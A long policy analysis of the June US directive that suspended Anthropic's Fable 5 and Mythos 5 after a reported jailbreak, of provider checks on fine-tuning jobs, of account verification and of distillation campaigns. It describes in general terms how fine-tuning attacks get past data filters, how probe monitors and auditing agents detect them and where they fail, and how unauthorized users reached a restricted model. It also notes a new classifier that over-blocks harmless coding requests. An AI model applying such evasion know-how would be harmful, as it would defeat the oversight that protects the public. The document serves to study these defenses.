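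The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) pointed out that this clause doesn't mention export controls, and that a covered model would be a strong candidate for them. The firm also thought developers would have little scope to contest a designation, because the evidence is classified and agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate".

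### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, for the general public, had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of critical software.

The official quoted by RedState said the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release and the company had declined. Anthropic didn't mention such a request in its public statements of 12 and 30 June. In the first, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had worked with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others before the launch, and that they had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable's safeguards.

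On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, telling it that it needed a licence before it could let any foreign national use either model, anywhere in the world. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried in News Times, says that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, Americans included, and left its other models running.

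#### Two accounts of one jailbreak

The government has said little about its reasons. In July, members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) handles such assessments.

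In its second statement, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

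Drawing on public reporting, the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the government's concern to a US company's warning about a bypass that opened up Mythos's unrestricted abilities, such as finding previously unknown flaws. Anthropic, by contrast, said in its first statement that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, which would mean an attacker gained nothing he could not get elsewhere. But if the warning was right, anyone with an ordinary account might have been able to use abilities meant for selected partners.

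Anthropic's technical account is the more specific one, but the company wanted its product back. Its first statement did not mention the exploit code. CAISI's researchers reportedly agreed that Fable's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but that report also comes from Anthropic.

Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no company could release a new one, because every safeguard now in use has such weaknesses. The government's caution is still understandable, because only the safeguards keep members of the public who use Fable 5 from getting the full abilities of Mythos 5.

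There was no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and to turn into an attack. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on added ability, because weaker models could do the same work. An agreed score would give officials and companies something specific to argue about, though the companies writing the scale would also influence when a government feels entitled to act.

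#### Who kept access, and who got it back

Some of Anthropic's partners kept access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Lutnick's letter did not name. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that about 200 organisations, including the US government, had received the preview. Two American companies, Dragos and Cisco, confirmed that they could still use it, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access. Constantin concluded that the export rule, not merit, determined who kept access.

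On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that Anthropic's work with the government on the risks had "yielded significant progress". Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards, because the government had approved the organisations that would use it.

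OpenAI released a new model the same day, as Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) noted. At the government's request, OpenAI released it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, citing BIS's evaluation of the risk the models "now" presented, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Trump's order four weeks earlier had disclaimed any mandatory approval system.

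Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, so ordinary users bear part of the burden of the settlement.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

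### Sorting users by nationality

On 12 June Anthropic said only that it was shutting the models off for everyone "to ensure compliance". On 30 June it wrote that it had done this because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

This is the company's own account, but it is plausible, because Anthropic had begun asking for photo ID only in April and did not ask everyone.

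Even a passport would not have been enough to show whether someone could use Fable 5. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export rules define foreign nationals as people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States. A Frenchwoman with permanent residence in New York could therefore use the model, but her brother, visiting her on holiday, could not, although both have French passports and might use the same internet connection.

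Checking nationality is even harder with business customers. Suppose an American hospital group has 500 employees who use Fable 5 through the group's own software, and 30 of them are foreign nationals. Anthropic sees requests from one American customer and cannot tell who typed each one. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies that the restriction could also cover contractors and automated tools that send requests to the model on a foreign employee's behalf.

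With several months' notice, Anthropic might have collected proof of citizenship or residence from individuals and required companies to certify their staff. The case shows that a provider without such records cannot quickly identify its foreign users, so it has to cut off everyone to comply with an immediate ban on foreigners. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had Fable 5, and checking them all would mean holding a vast collection of identity documents.

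Nationality is also a poor guide to what someone will do with a model. Lutnick's original rule would have let an American criminal use Fable 5 and shut out the security team of a British hospital. In his second letter, he dropped the nationality test for approved organisations, so their foreign staff could use Mythos 5. The government ended up vetting organisations, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their trusted access programmes.

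### Is using a model an export?

Export law was written for things that someone hands over, such as a machine or a technical drawing. It also covers some transfers inside the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, the law treats this as an export to China, called a "deemed export".

A Claude user receives only answers, not the model's parameters or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the technology. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export, and Mayer Brown reports that the industry has relied on that advice.

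The Commerce Department could reply that access to a model is equivalent to a transfer, because a foreign laboratory could use distillation to copy the model's abilities from its answers. The essay doubts that this argument would succeed. Giving a foreigner a finished program inside the United States is not a deemed export, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

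The letter's scope is another weak point. Commerce relied partly on a rule against helping the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, but the restriction applied to every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence supports a fear of foreign intelligence services obtaining such capabilities, but it found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement based on that fear.

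On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers. A week later Lutnick withdrew the controls. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had pressed for the bill, apparently because it thought existing law was not enough.

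In November BIS nevertheless issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, though not to AI models. Suppliers need a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or certain other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including who owns its customers. The licensing test resembles Anthropic's ownership test and is far easier to apply than a rule about each user's nationality.

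The same rule formally ended a Biden-era control on exporting the parameters of the most advanced closed-weight models, which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists among the rule's main changes. The Trump administration had already said it would not enforce the control. It removed this published control five months after using a private letter to restrict two models.

### A review that outsiders cannot inspect

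The White House said in August that it had finished the voluntary testing framework on time, but did not publish it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reported that the tests were classified and that officials had not said which models the framework was likely to cover or when testing would begin. The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models. If so, developers could publish a model as good at hacking as a covered one without any review, even though nobody can recall it once it is published.

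Some secrecy is justified, since publishing detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers measure and improve their own models. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argued in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that the government could keep those details secret and still publish its definition of a covered model and its criteria for judging one. Without this information, outsiders can't tell why a company failed, or whether a company passed because its model was safe or because it had friends in the White House.

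Five Democratic senators raised similar objections in a letter dated 3 August. They asked which agencies would decide that a model was a security risk, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal.

The framework is legally voluntary, but a company that stays out takes a risk. When a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". After seeing Anthropic lose two models for more than two weeks, other developers will probably join.

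In October Trump created another body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal work on AI, and put the director of national intelligence in charge, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). In early December iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported on a meeting between AI companies and US officials. The companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 and assess whether they are keeping to a voluntary accord they signed with Trump in September. These commitments concern how the companies are supervised and do not settle who may use a model.

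### Was Anthropic singled out?

The June directive came after months of conflict. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, because the company would not let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose" without exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic is challenging in court. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the directive as further punishment.

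Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the administration was attacking Anthropic or being extremely cautious about national security. He found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep Britons from using American models. Others thought Anthropic had brought this on itself. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

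The timing and the choice of target make punishment plausible, especially if GPT-5.5 could do the same work, as Anthropic claims. But the government withdrew the controls after 18 days, and in the meantime it also asked OpenAI to limit a release. These actions look more like an improvised security policy than a campaign against one company. The government may still have acted arbitrarily. Kessler confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review and said none was required. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee questioning him, objected that major policy now often takes the form of private letters to individual companies.

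The directive also hurt people it was meant to protect, because the companies Anthropic had picked to repair critical software with Mythos 5 lost access to the model for two weeks. A short delay can help defenders if they use it to fix their systems, but this one took a tool away from some of those doing the fixing. The five senators also warned that unpredictable restrictions could drive customers towards Chinese models, which the directive could not restrict.

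Anthropic's proposed remedy is a law that would let the government block unsafe deployments. In its first statement, the company called for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On 30 June it added that the rules should apply equally to all developers of the most advanced models. Anthropic was asking for a stronger formal power than the administration said it wanted. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

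Anthropic has a stake in the policy it supports. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has accused it of using fear to win regulation that favours it, and a large company can bear the cost of a review more easily than a small one. Still, a published standard and a right of appeal would also protect its competitors.

A statute would have to let officials act quickly, because a dangerous capability can spread within hours of a model's release. Congress could allow an immediate suspension and require the government to give its reasons to a court within days. That would have helped Anthropic in June, but it would have done less for ENISA, which would still have depended on American officials for access to an American company's model.

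## Can a provider tell harmful fine-tuning from harmless?

The June directive restricted who could use two finished models. A provider that sells fine-tuning has a harder decision, because each customer creates a different model that nobody could test beforehand. The provider has to decide whether that model is safe to run and whether the customer meant harm.

### From a file of examples to a new model

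Suppose an insurance company wants a model to sort letters into its own 40 categories. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes how to train one. The company uploads a file of examples, each of which pairs a request with the answer the company wants. The file needs at least ten examples, and OpenAI recommends starting with 50, so a small firm can prepare one in a few days. The company then chooses a base model and starts a job, and OpenAI's computers adjust the model's parameters to make its answers more like those in the file. The company uses the new model through the same API as before.

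Before fine-tuning starts, a provider can check who the customer is and what is in the training file. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for GPT-4o and other older models, says that Azure scans the training examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If any content exceeds a set severity level, the job fails, and Azure tells the customer which categories caused the failure and does not charge for the job.

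During fine-tuning, the provider can mix in its own examples of the model refusing dangerous requests, so that the model keeps refusing them.

After training, the provider can test the new model before the customer can use it. OpenAI tests it in 13 categories, including advice on breaking the law and instructions for self-harm, and blocks it if too many answers in any one category fail. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and blocks it if the rate of harmful answers exceeds a limit that customers cannot change.

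Once the model is in use, the provider can still filter requests and answers, as it does for models that nobody has fine-tuned.

Some of the checks conflict with customers' privacy. A hospital's training examples, for instance, may contain patients' records. Microsoft promises not to store training data for its evaluations and to keep only the verdict, which would not help it work out why a fine-tuned model later caused harm.

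### Why checking each example is not enough

A content filter checks whether each training example is harmful by itself, so it cannot detect harm that arises only from the examples' combined effect. All the examples adjust the same parameters, and the model learns whatever they have in common. A retailer might train a model on 500 polite exchanges in which the assistant always does what the customer wants. Each exchange is harmless, but the model may learn to refuse less often, including when it should refuse.

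Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed in *Covert Malicious Finetuning* that a determined customer could defeat checks on the training data, the finished model and its later use.

People often pay for fine-tuning because their material is odd and the original model handles it badly, so a provider that rejected every odd-looking file could turn away harmless customers. A filter trained mostly on everyday English might flag a file about proteins or one in Kashmiri. Halawi and colleagues concluded that it is difficult to define normal data without excluding such customers.

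Customers with no harmful intent can also weaken a model's safeguards. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported this in 2023, in experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Halawi and colleagues saw a mild case in GPT-4. After they trained it only on harmless examples, it followed about nine of 520 harmful instructions (1.7%), up from about three (0.6%). This can happen because training rewards the model for matching the customer's examples, and none of those examples reward it for continuing to refuse.

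Those models are old, but *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) still lists subtle, unintended damage from harmless data as a challenge. Some of the paper's false alarms came from models that innocent customers might have made and that really had become less safe.

Whether those should count as false alarms is debatable. A provider would be right not to run the model but wrong to ban the customer. OpenAI and Microsoft separate the two decisions to some extent, since they tell a customer whose model fails which categories it failed and let the customer correct the data and try again.

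### Monitors that look inside the tuned model

Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, looked for harm in the model's internal activity instead of its training data. Halawi and colleagues had suggested this the year before, reasoning that a model cannot discuss bombs without representing them internally, even if the conversation looks innocent.

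The monitor is a probe, like the ones Anthropic used to look for signs of test awareness that a model hadn't written down. For each request to the tuned model, the probe takes the activations from one layer at the last token of the text and converts them into a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the request is more likely to be harmful. The provider decides which scores lead to a refusal and which to a further check. The probe adds very little computation.

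To test the idea, Youstra and colleagues fine-tuned many versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They trained some on harmless material, such as general questions and protein biology, and others with attacks designed to escape screening. They built a single probe from four harmless and four harmful versions, then tested it on new requests to those eight. They also tested it on versions not used to build it, three of them harmful. Two of these three came from attacks related to those used to build the probe, and the third came from a different family of attacks.

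They compared the probe with OpenAI's standard moderation filter, a separate Claude model that checked the conversation, and the tuned model, which judged the request itself. The table shows how much of the harmful material each method detected.

| Method | Familiar attacks (worst of four) | First related attack | Second related attack | Attack from a new family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 100% | 96.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
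| Separate Claude model | 45.8% | 100% | 80.7% | 100% |
| Tuned model judging itself | 87.4% | 99.7% | 88.5% | 99.7% |
| Standard moderation filter | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |

The probe averaged 98.5% on the three unfamiliar attacks, slightly below the "over 99%" that Youstra and colleagues report overall. Claude and the tuned model each beat the probe on two of the three. But each also did much worse on at least one attack, and a provider doesn't know in advance which attack it will face.

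Another weakness of self-judgement is that the customer has trained the model doing the judging, and may have trained it to judge badly. In the 2024 study, a harmful version of GPT-4 did judge well, correctly flagging 99.2% of its own harmful answers, while the original GPT-4 flagged only 4.2% of them.

The false-alarm rate is less clear from the results. Youstra and colleagues call it "low to moderate" and plot it on graphs without stating a figure. The probe was right at least 99.6% of the time on the harmless versions, but these tests included both harmful and ordinary requests, so this does not give the false-alarm rate. The rate matters a great deal for a monitor that checks every request. If a customer's model handles 100,000 requests a day, a 1% rate would interrupt about 1,000 of them.

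Youstra and colleagues did not test the probe against attackers who knew about it and adapted. The probe also depended on examples of similar attacks, so a wholly new kind of attack might get past it. When the team built it only from openly harmful requests, it did poorly on unfamiliar attacks, and adding a single family of attacks made it much better. They also found that information about harm was spread over at least 100 independent patterns in the activations, so a probe that follows one pattern may miss harm that shows up in another.

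Perhaps the most useful result for a provider is that one probe worked on versions of the model that were not used to train it. Anthropic, which paid for some of the study's computing, would not have to build a new monitor for every customer. But the evidence comes from one base model and from harmful versions that the researchers made themselves.

### Auditing a model before its release

A monitor of this kind acts only after the customer has started using the model. To catch harmful models earlier, Egler and colleagues used an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4, which could read the training file, question the model before and after fine-tuning, run a standard safety test and write small programs. The agent decided when to stop investigating and then gave the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

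The agent audited eight harmful models and five harmless ones, running 20 audits of each model with each set of tools. Every example used to train the harmful models had passed content moderation. The harmless models included one trained in Kashmiri and one trained on protein data.

The agent detected 56.2% of the harmful models at a false-alarm rate of 1% when it had all its tools. It detected 23.1% with only the training file and 19.4% with only the standard safety test. It did better when it could use what it found in the file to decide how to test the model. This supports Halawi and colleagues' warning that a fixed safety test is not enough.

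However, the 56.2% detection rate depends on allowing one false alarm, since each set of tools produced 100 audits of harmless models and the false-alarm rate was set at 1%. If the provider sets the pass mark so that there are no false alarms, detection drops to 6.2%. A smaller set of tools detected 45.3% without any false alarms. The study also can't show how often a real provider would stop innocent customers, because it used only five harmless models and real customers' data would be far more varied.

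If these rates held and 10 of every 10,000 fine-tuning jobs were malicious, the agent would flag five or six of the malicious jobs and about 100 innocent ones. Banning all of those customers automatically would be unfair, but a few employees could review the flagged jobs by hand. One advantage of checking models before release is that there are far fewer jobs to review than requests. Four or five harmful models would still get through, which is a reason to monitor how models are used as well.

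### Reserving fine-tuning for trusted partners

Halawi and colleagues drew a more cautious conclusion from their results, proposing practical limits on fine-tuning for models far more capable than the open-weight alternatives. A provider might, for example, offer it only to trusted partners and monitor what they do. At the time, OpenAI already let only trusted commercial partners fine-tune GPT-4.

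The limit applies only to the most capable models because, for weaker ones, an attacker could instead fine-tune an open-weight model that is nearly as good. The argument therefore depends on how far behind the open-weight models are. The 2024 experiments also suggest that better models need more protection. The attack worked on GPT-4 but not on the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not learn what the attack required.

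Halawi and colleagues called this a "middle-of-the-road solution" and did not work out its drawbacks. Small firms might find it harder to qualify, as with trusted access programmes. A start-up that was turned down would have to compete using a weaker model or one it could not adapt. Outside researchers would also lose access unless the provider made an exception for evaluators, who fine-tune models to look for hidden abilities.

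Vetting doesn't prevent accidents either. A reputable bank can train a model on harmless data and damage the model's safeguards without noticing, so the provider would still have to test the finished model.

A provider can avoid some of these problems by doing the fine-tuning itself. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4-Cyber, whose vetted users received a specialised model without choosing any of the training data. This works when many customers need the same thing, but it would not help an insurance company with 40 categories of its own.

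### OpenAI stops selling fine-tuning to the public

OpenAI promoted fine-tuning heavily when it launched the service for GPT-4o in 2024, giving every organisation a million free training tokens a day for a limited period. In May 2026 it announced that it was closing the self-serve platform, where customers could start fine-tuning jobs without negotiating with the company.

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start doing so from 7 May 2026. From 2 July, organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days could not create new fine-tuning jobs either. From 6 January 2027, the remaining active customers will also be unable to create them.

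Customers can keep using their existing tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI scheduled the removal of tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano for 23 October 2026. It normally promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. Customers cannot move a tuned model elsewhere, because OpenAI holds the parameters. They still have the training file and can use it to train another company's model, but they will have to pay for the training again.

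OpenAI said it was shutting down self-serve fine-tuning because fewer customers needed it. In an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), it described models such as GPT-5.5 as "much better at following instructions and formats" than earlier ones. By OpenAI's account, customers could now get the results they wanted by writing better prompts, which was cheaper and faster than fine-tuning.

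This is plausible, since the insurance company could now put its 40 categories and a few examples into each request. Sawers also quotes the consultant Rinat Abdullin, who thinks fine-tuning works but has become too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer guessed that OpenAI was short of computing power, and another asked whether the money spent on a tuned model would now be wasted.

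OpenAI did not present the withdrawal as a safety measure, and there is no good evidence that it was one. By then, its guide to supervised fine-tuning listed only GPT-4.1 models, which were far from its most capable. Microsoft also kept offering fine-tuning of OpenAI models, which suggests OpenAI did not consider it too dangerous, although OpenAI may not control what Microsoft sells.

From January, the public will no longer be able to fine-tune OpenAI's closed-weight models through its self-serve platform, so OpenAI will have no new jobs there to screen for harm.

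### What other companies still offer

How long Microsoft offers fine-tuning depends on the model and on when the customer signed up. Microsoft gave new customers until 31 March 2026 to start fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) on its developer blog. Existing customers could continue training until at least the end of September and use the tuned models until 31 March 2027. For the GPT-4.1 models, Microsoft planned to keep training open until it retires the base models and to run the tuned versions for another year, whereas OpenAI does not let customers use tuned models after the base model is retired.

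In April, Microsoft (2026) made reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini available in more than 13 Azure regions. With this method, the customer supplies a way of grading answers instead of a file of correct ones. In May, Microsoft announced the same service for GPT-5, a newer and stronger model, at "gated" general availability, which suggests that customers need approval. A provider that offers this method has to judge the grading rule as well as the data, since the model learns to produce whatever earns a high grade.

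Google has been expanding its fine-tuning service. According to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November, after previews earlier in the year for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Flash is Google's faster and cheaper line, and the November announcement does not cover the newer Gemini 4 models. Sawers reported in May that business customers could still fine-tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's Bedrock platform, but did not name the versions.

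Microsoft and Google also fine-tune open-weight models for customers who don't want to run the computers themselves. Microsoft offers Ministral-3B and Qwen3 32B, and has announced Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Google's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers models such as Llama 3.1. Customers can change all of a model's parameters, which may give better results, or only a small part, which is cheaper and needs less data.

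A cloud company can screen fine-tuning jobs on open-weight models like any other, but a customer it turns away can train the same model elsewhere. Refusing a job is more effective with Gemini or GPT-5, because the customer has no copy of the model to train.

### When a customer becomes a provider under EU law

The EU AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, which is normally the company that developed it. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most powerful models.

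As a rule of thumb, the Commission looks at whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model. Customers of closed-weight models often don't know that figure and can't estimate it. In that case, they use a third of a fixed threshold. For models with systemic risk, the threshold is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models, the threshold is 10²³, so the limit is about 3.3 × 10²².

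Almost no ordinary customer will come close to the limit for a model with systemic risk. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token. If the insurance company trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 50 million tokens, it would use 6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10⁷, or 3 × 10¹⁹, operations. It would need more than 100,000 times as many to reach the limit.

A company that passes the limit and puts its model on the EU market takes on a provider's duties, such as providing technical documentation and a summary of the training data, but only for the changes it made. If the model poses systemic risk, the company also has to assess and reduce that risk. The guidelines show how the Commission interprets the Act, but the EU's courts could interpret it differently.

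Computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a change to a model is, though it is a reasonable measure of the work involved. A small fine-tuning job can weaken a model's safeguards and still fall far below the limit. In that case, only the original developer, not the customer, has a provider's duties under these rules.

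## Does a verified account show who is using the model?

Limiting a capability to trusted customers only works if those customers are the ones using it. Suppose a security engineer at a water company shows a provider her passport and gets access to a model that helps with penetration tests. The provider knows that a real person passed its check, but a month later it can't be sure that she is still the one using the account, because a thief may have her login or she may have lent it to a friend. Even if she is using it herself, she may be testing a competitor's network instead of her employer's.

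Different controls bear on each of these facts.

| What the provider wants to know | Controls that help | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A real person passed the check | Photo ID and selfie, company registers, a limit on accounts per person | She passed it on somebody else's behalf |
| She is the one using the account | Security keys, logins that work on only one device, repeated checks | She lends her device or passes on other people's requests |
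| She is using it for the approved purpose | A declared purpose, content classifiers, stored records, comparisons across accounts | Each request looks legitimate by itself |

A control that checks one fact well may not check another. A content classifier can block a request for malware no matter who sends it, but it won't stop someone with a stolen account from getting help with a spreadsheet. Requiring a selfie at every login would make it harder to use someone else's account, but it wouldn't suit a company whose software sends requests unattended.

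### What a 95% check lets through

Suppose that 1,000,000 people apply for a verified account and 100 of them intend to misuse the model. The provider's check stops 95 of those 100, admits the other 5, and wrongly rejects 2% of the legitimate applicants, which is 19,998 people. These numbers are invented, but any check on a large group with few attackers will have a similar problem.

Only about one in 211 rejected applicants meant any harm, so a rejection is very weak evidence that a person means harm. The provider needs to fund an appeals process. If all 20,093 rejected applicants appealed and each appeal took 15 minutes, the reviews would take about 5,000 hours, or more than two years of work for one employee.

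Appeals can also let attackers in. If reviewers accepted 90% of appeals from legitimate applicants, they would restore access to about 18,000 people. If they also accepted 10% of appeals from attackers, the number of attackers with accounts would rise from 5 to 14 or 15. Reviewers therefore need to ask for new evidence, such as a call to the applicant's employer, instead of rechecking the same documents.

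Repeated applications, which Anthropic's cybersecurity programme allows, have a similar effect. If an attacker had a 5% chance of approval on each application, independently of earlier attempts, he would have a 23% chance of being approved within five attempts. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns why he failed may do better next time, but one who has no company to register will probably fail again.

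After the first round, the provider has 979,907 customers, and 5 of them are attackers. A monitor that detected all 5 and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would flag about 980 innocent customers. As with flagged fine-tuning jobs, a person should review these accounts before the provider bans anyone.

The check also covers only the day the account opened. Suppose that over the next year, one in 1,000 of the legitimate accounts is stolen, lent or sold. The provider would then have about 980 accounts with an unknown user, almost 200 times the number of attackers who got past the check, though most of these users might be harmless. Raising the check's success rate from 95% to 99% would keep out four more attackers but have no effect on the 980 accounts.

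### Real customers, other users

In a civil lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI service, bypassing the safeguards and reselling the access. According to Microsoft, people used the service to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The credentials belonged to real, paying customers, so a stricter identity check at sign-up would not have prevented this.

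A federal court in Virginia let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on, and in February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Unlike a ban, a lawsuit can reach the people behind an account. But Microsoft first had to identify them, and all four lived outside the United States.

Anthropic reserved Claude Mythos Preview for selected defenders because of the model's hacking ability. A small group of outsiders got access on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model, through the environment of one of Anthropic's vendors. Bloomberg broke the story on 21 April, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. By then the group had been using the model regularly for two weeks. It still had access, according to the Bloomberg report cited in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A group of users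 leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*.

The members belonged to a private online forum that gathers information about unreleased models. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and reportedly said they were acting out of curiosity. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that the group did not use the model for cybersecurity, reportedly because it wanted to avoid detection. If that is true, fear of monitoring limited what the members did, even though monitoring had apparently not led Anthropic to them. Bloomberg's source also claimed the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

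Anthropic said it was investigating the report and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. In this early statement, Anthropic did not say what the group had asked the model to do, so the claim that the use was harmless rested on Bloomberg's source.

The Next Web reported that someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor appears to have helped the group. Anthropic had approved the vendor, but people it had not approved were using the model. A content classifier would not have found them if their requests were harmless. Anthropic would have had to notice that someone in the vendor's environment was doing work unrelated to the vendor's job.

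David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. That risk is a good reason to keep the number of users small. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but a forum member getting access with a contractor's help is not evidence that a foreign intelligence service has done so.

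### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

A laboratory that copies a model by distillation may use thousands of false identities, each of which looks to the provider like a separate customer.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this. It counted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude by MiniMax, more than 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 by DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. Much of the access came through relays.

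Anthropic later reported larger campaigns. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to a news story carried by WDEZ, Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories and attributed the largest campaign to Alibaba. As Uren noted in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026), the company had already made that accusation in June.

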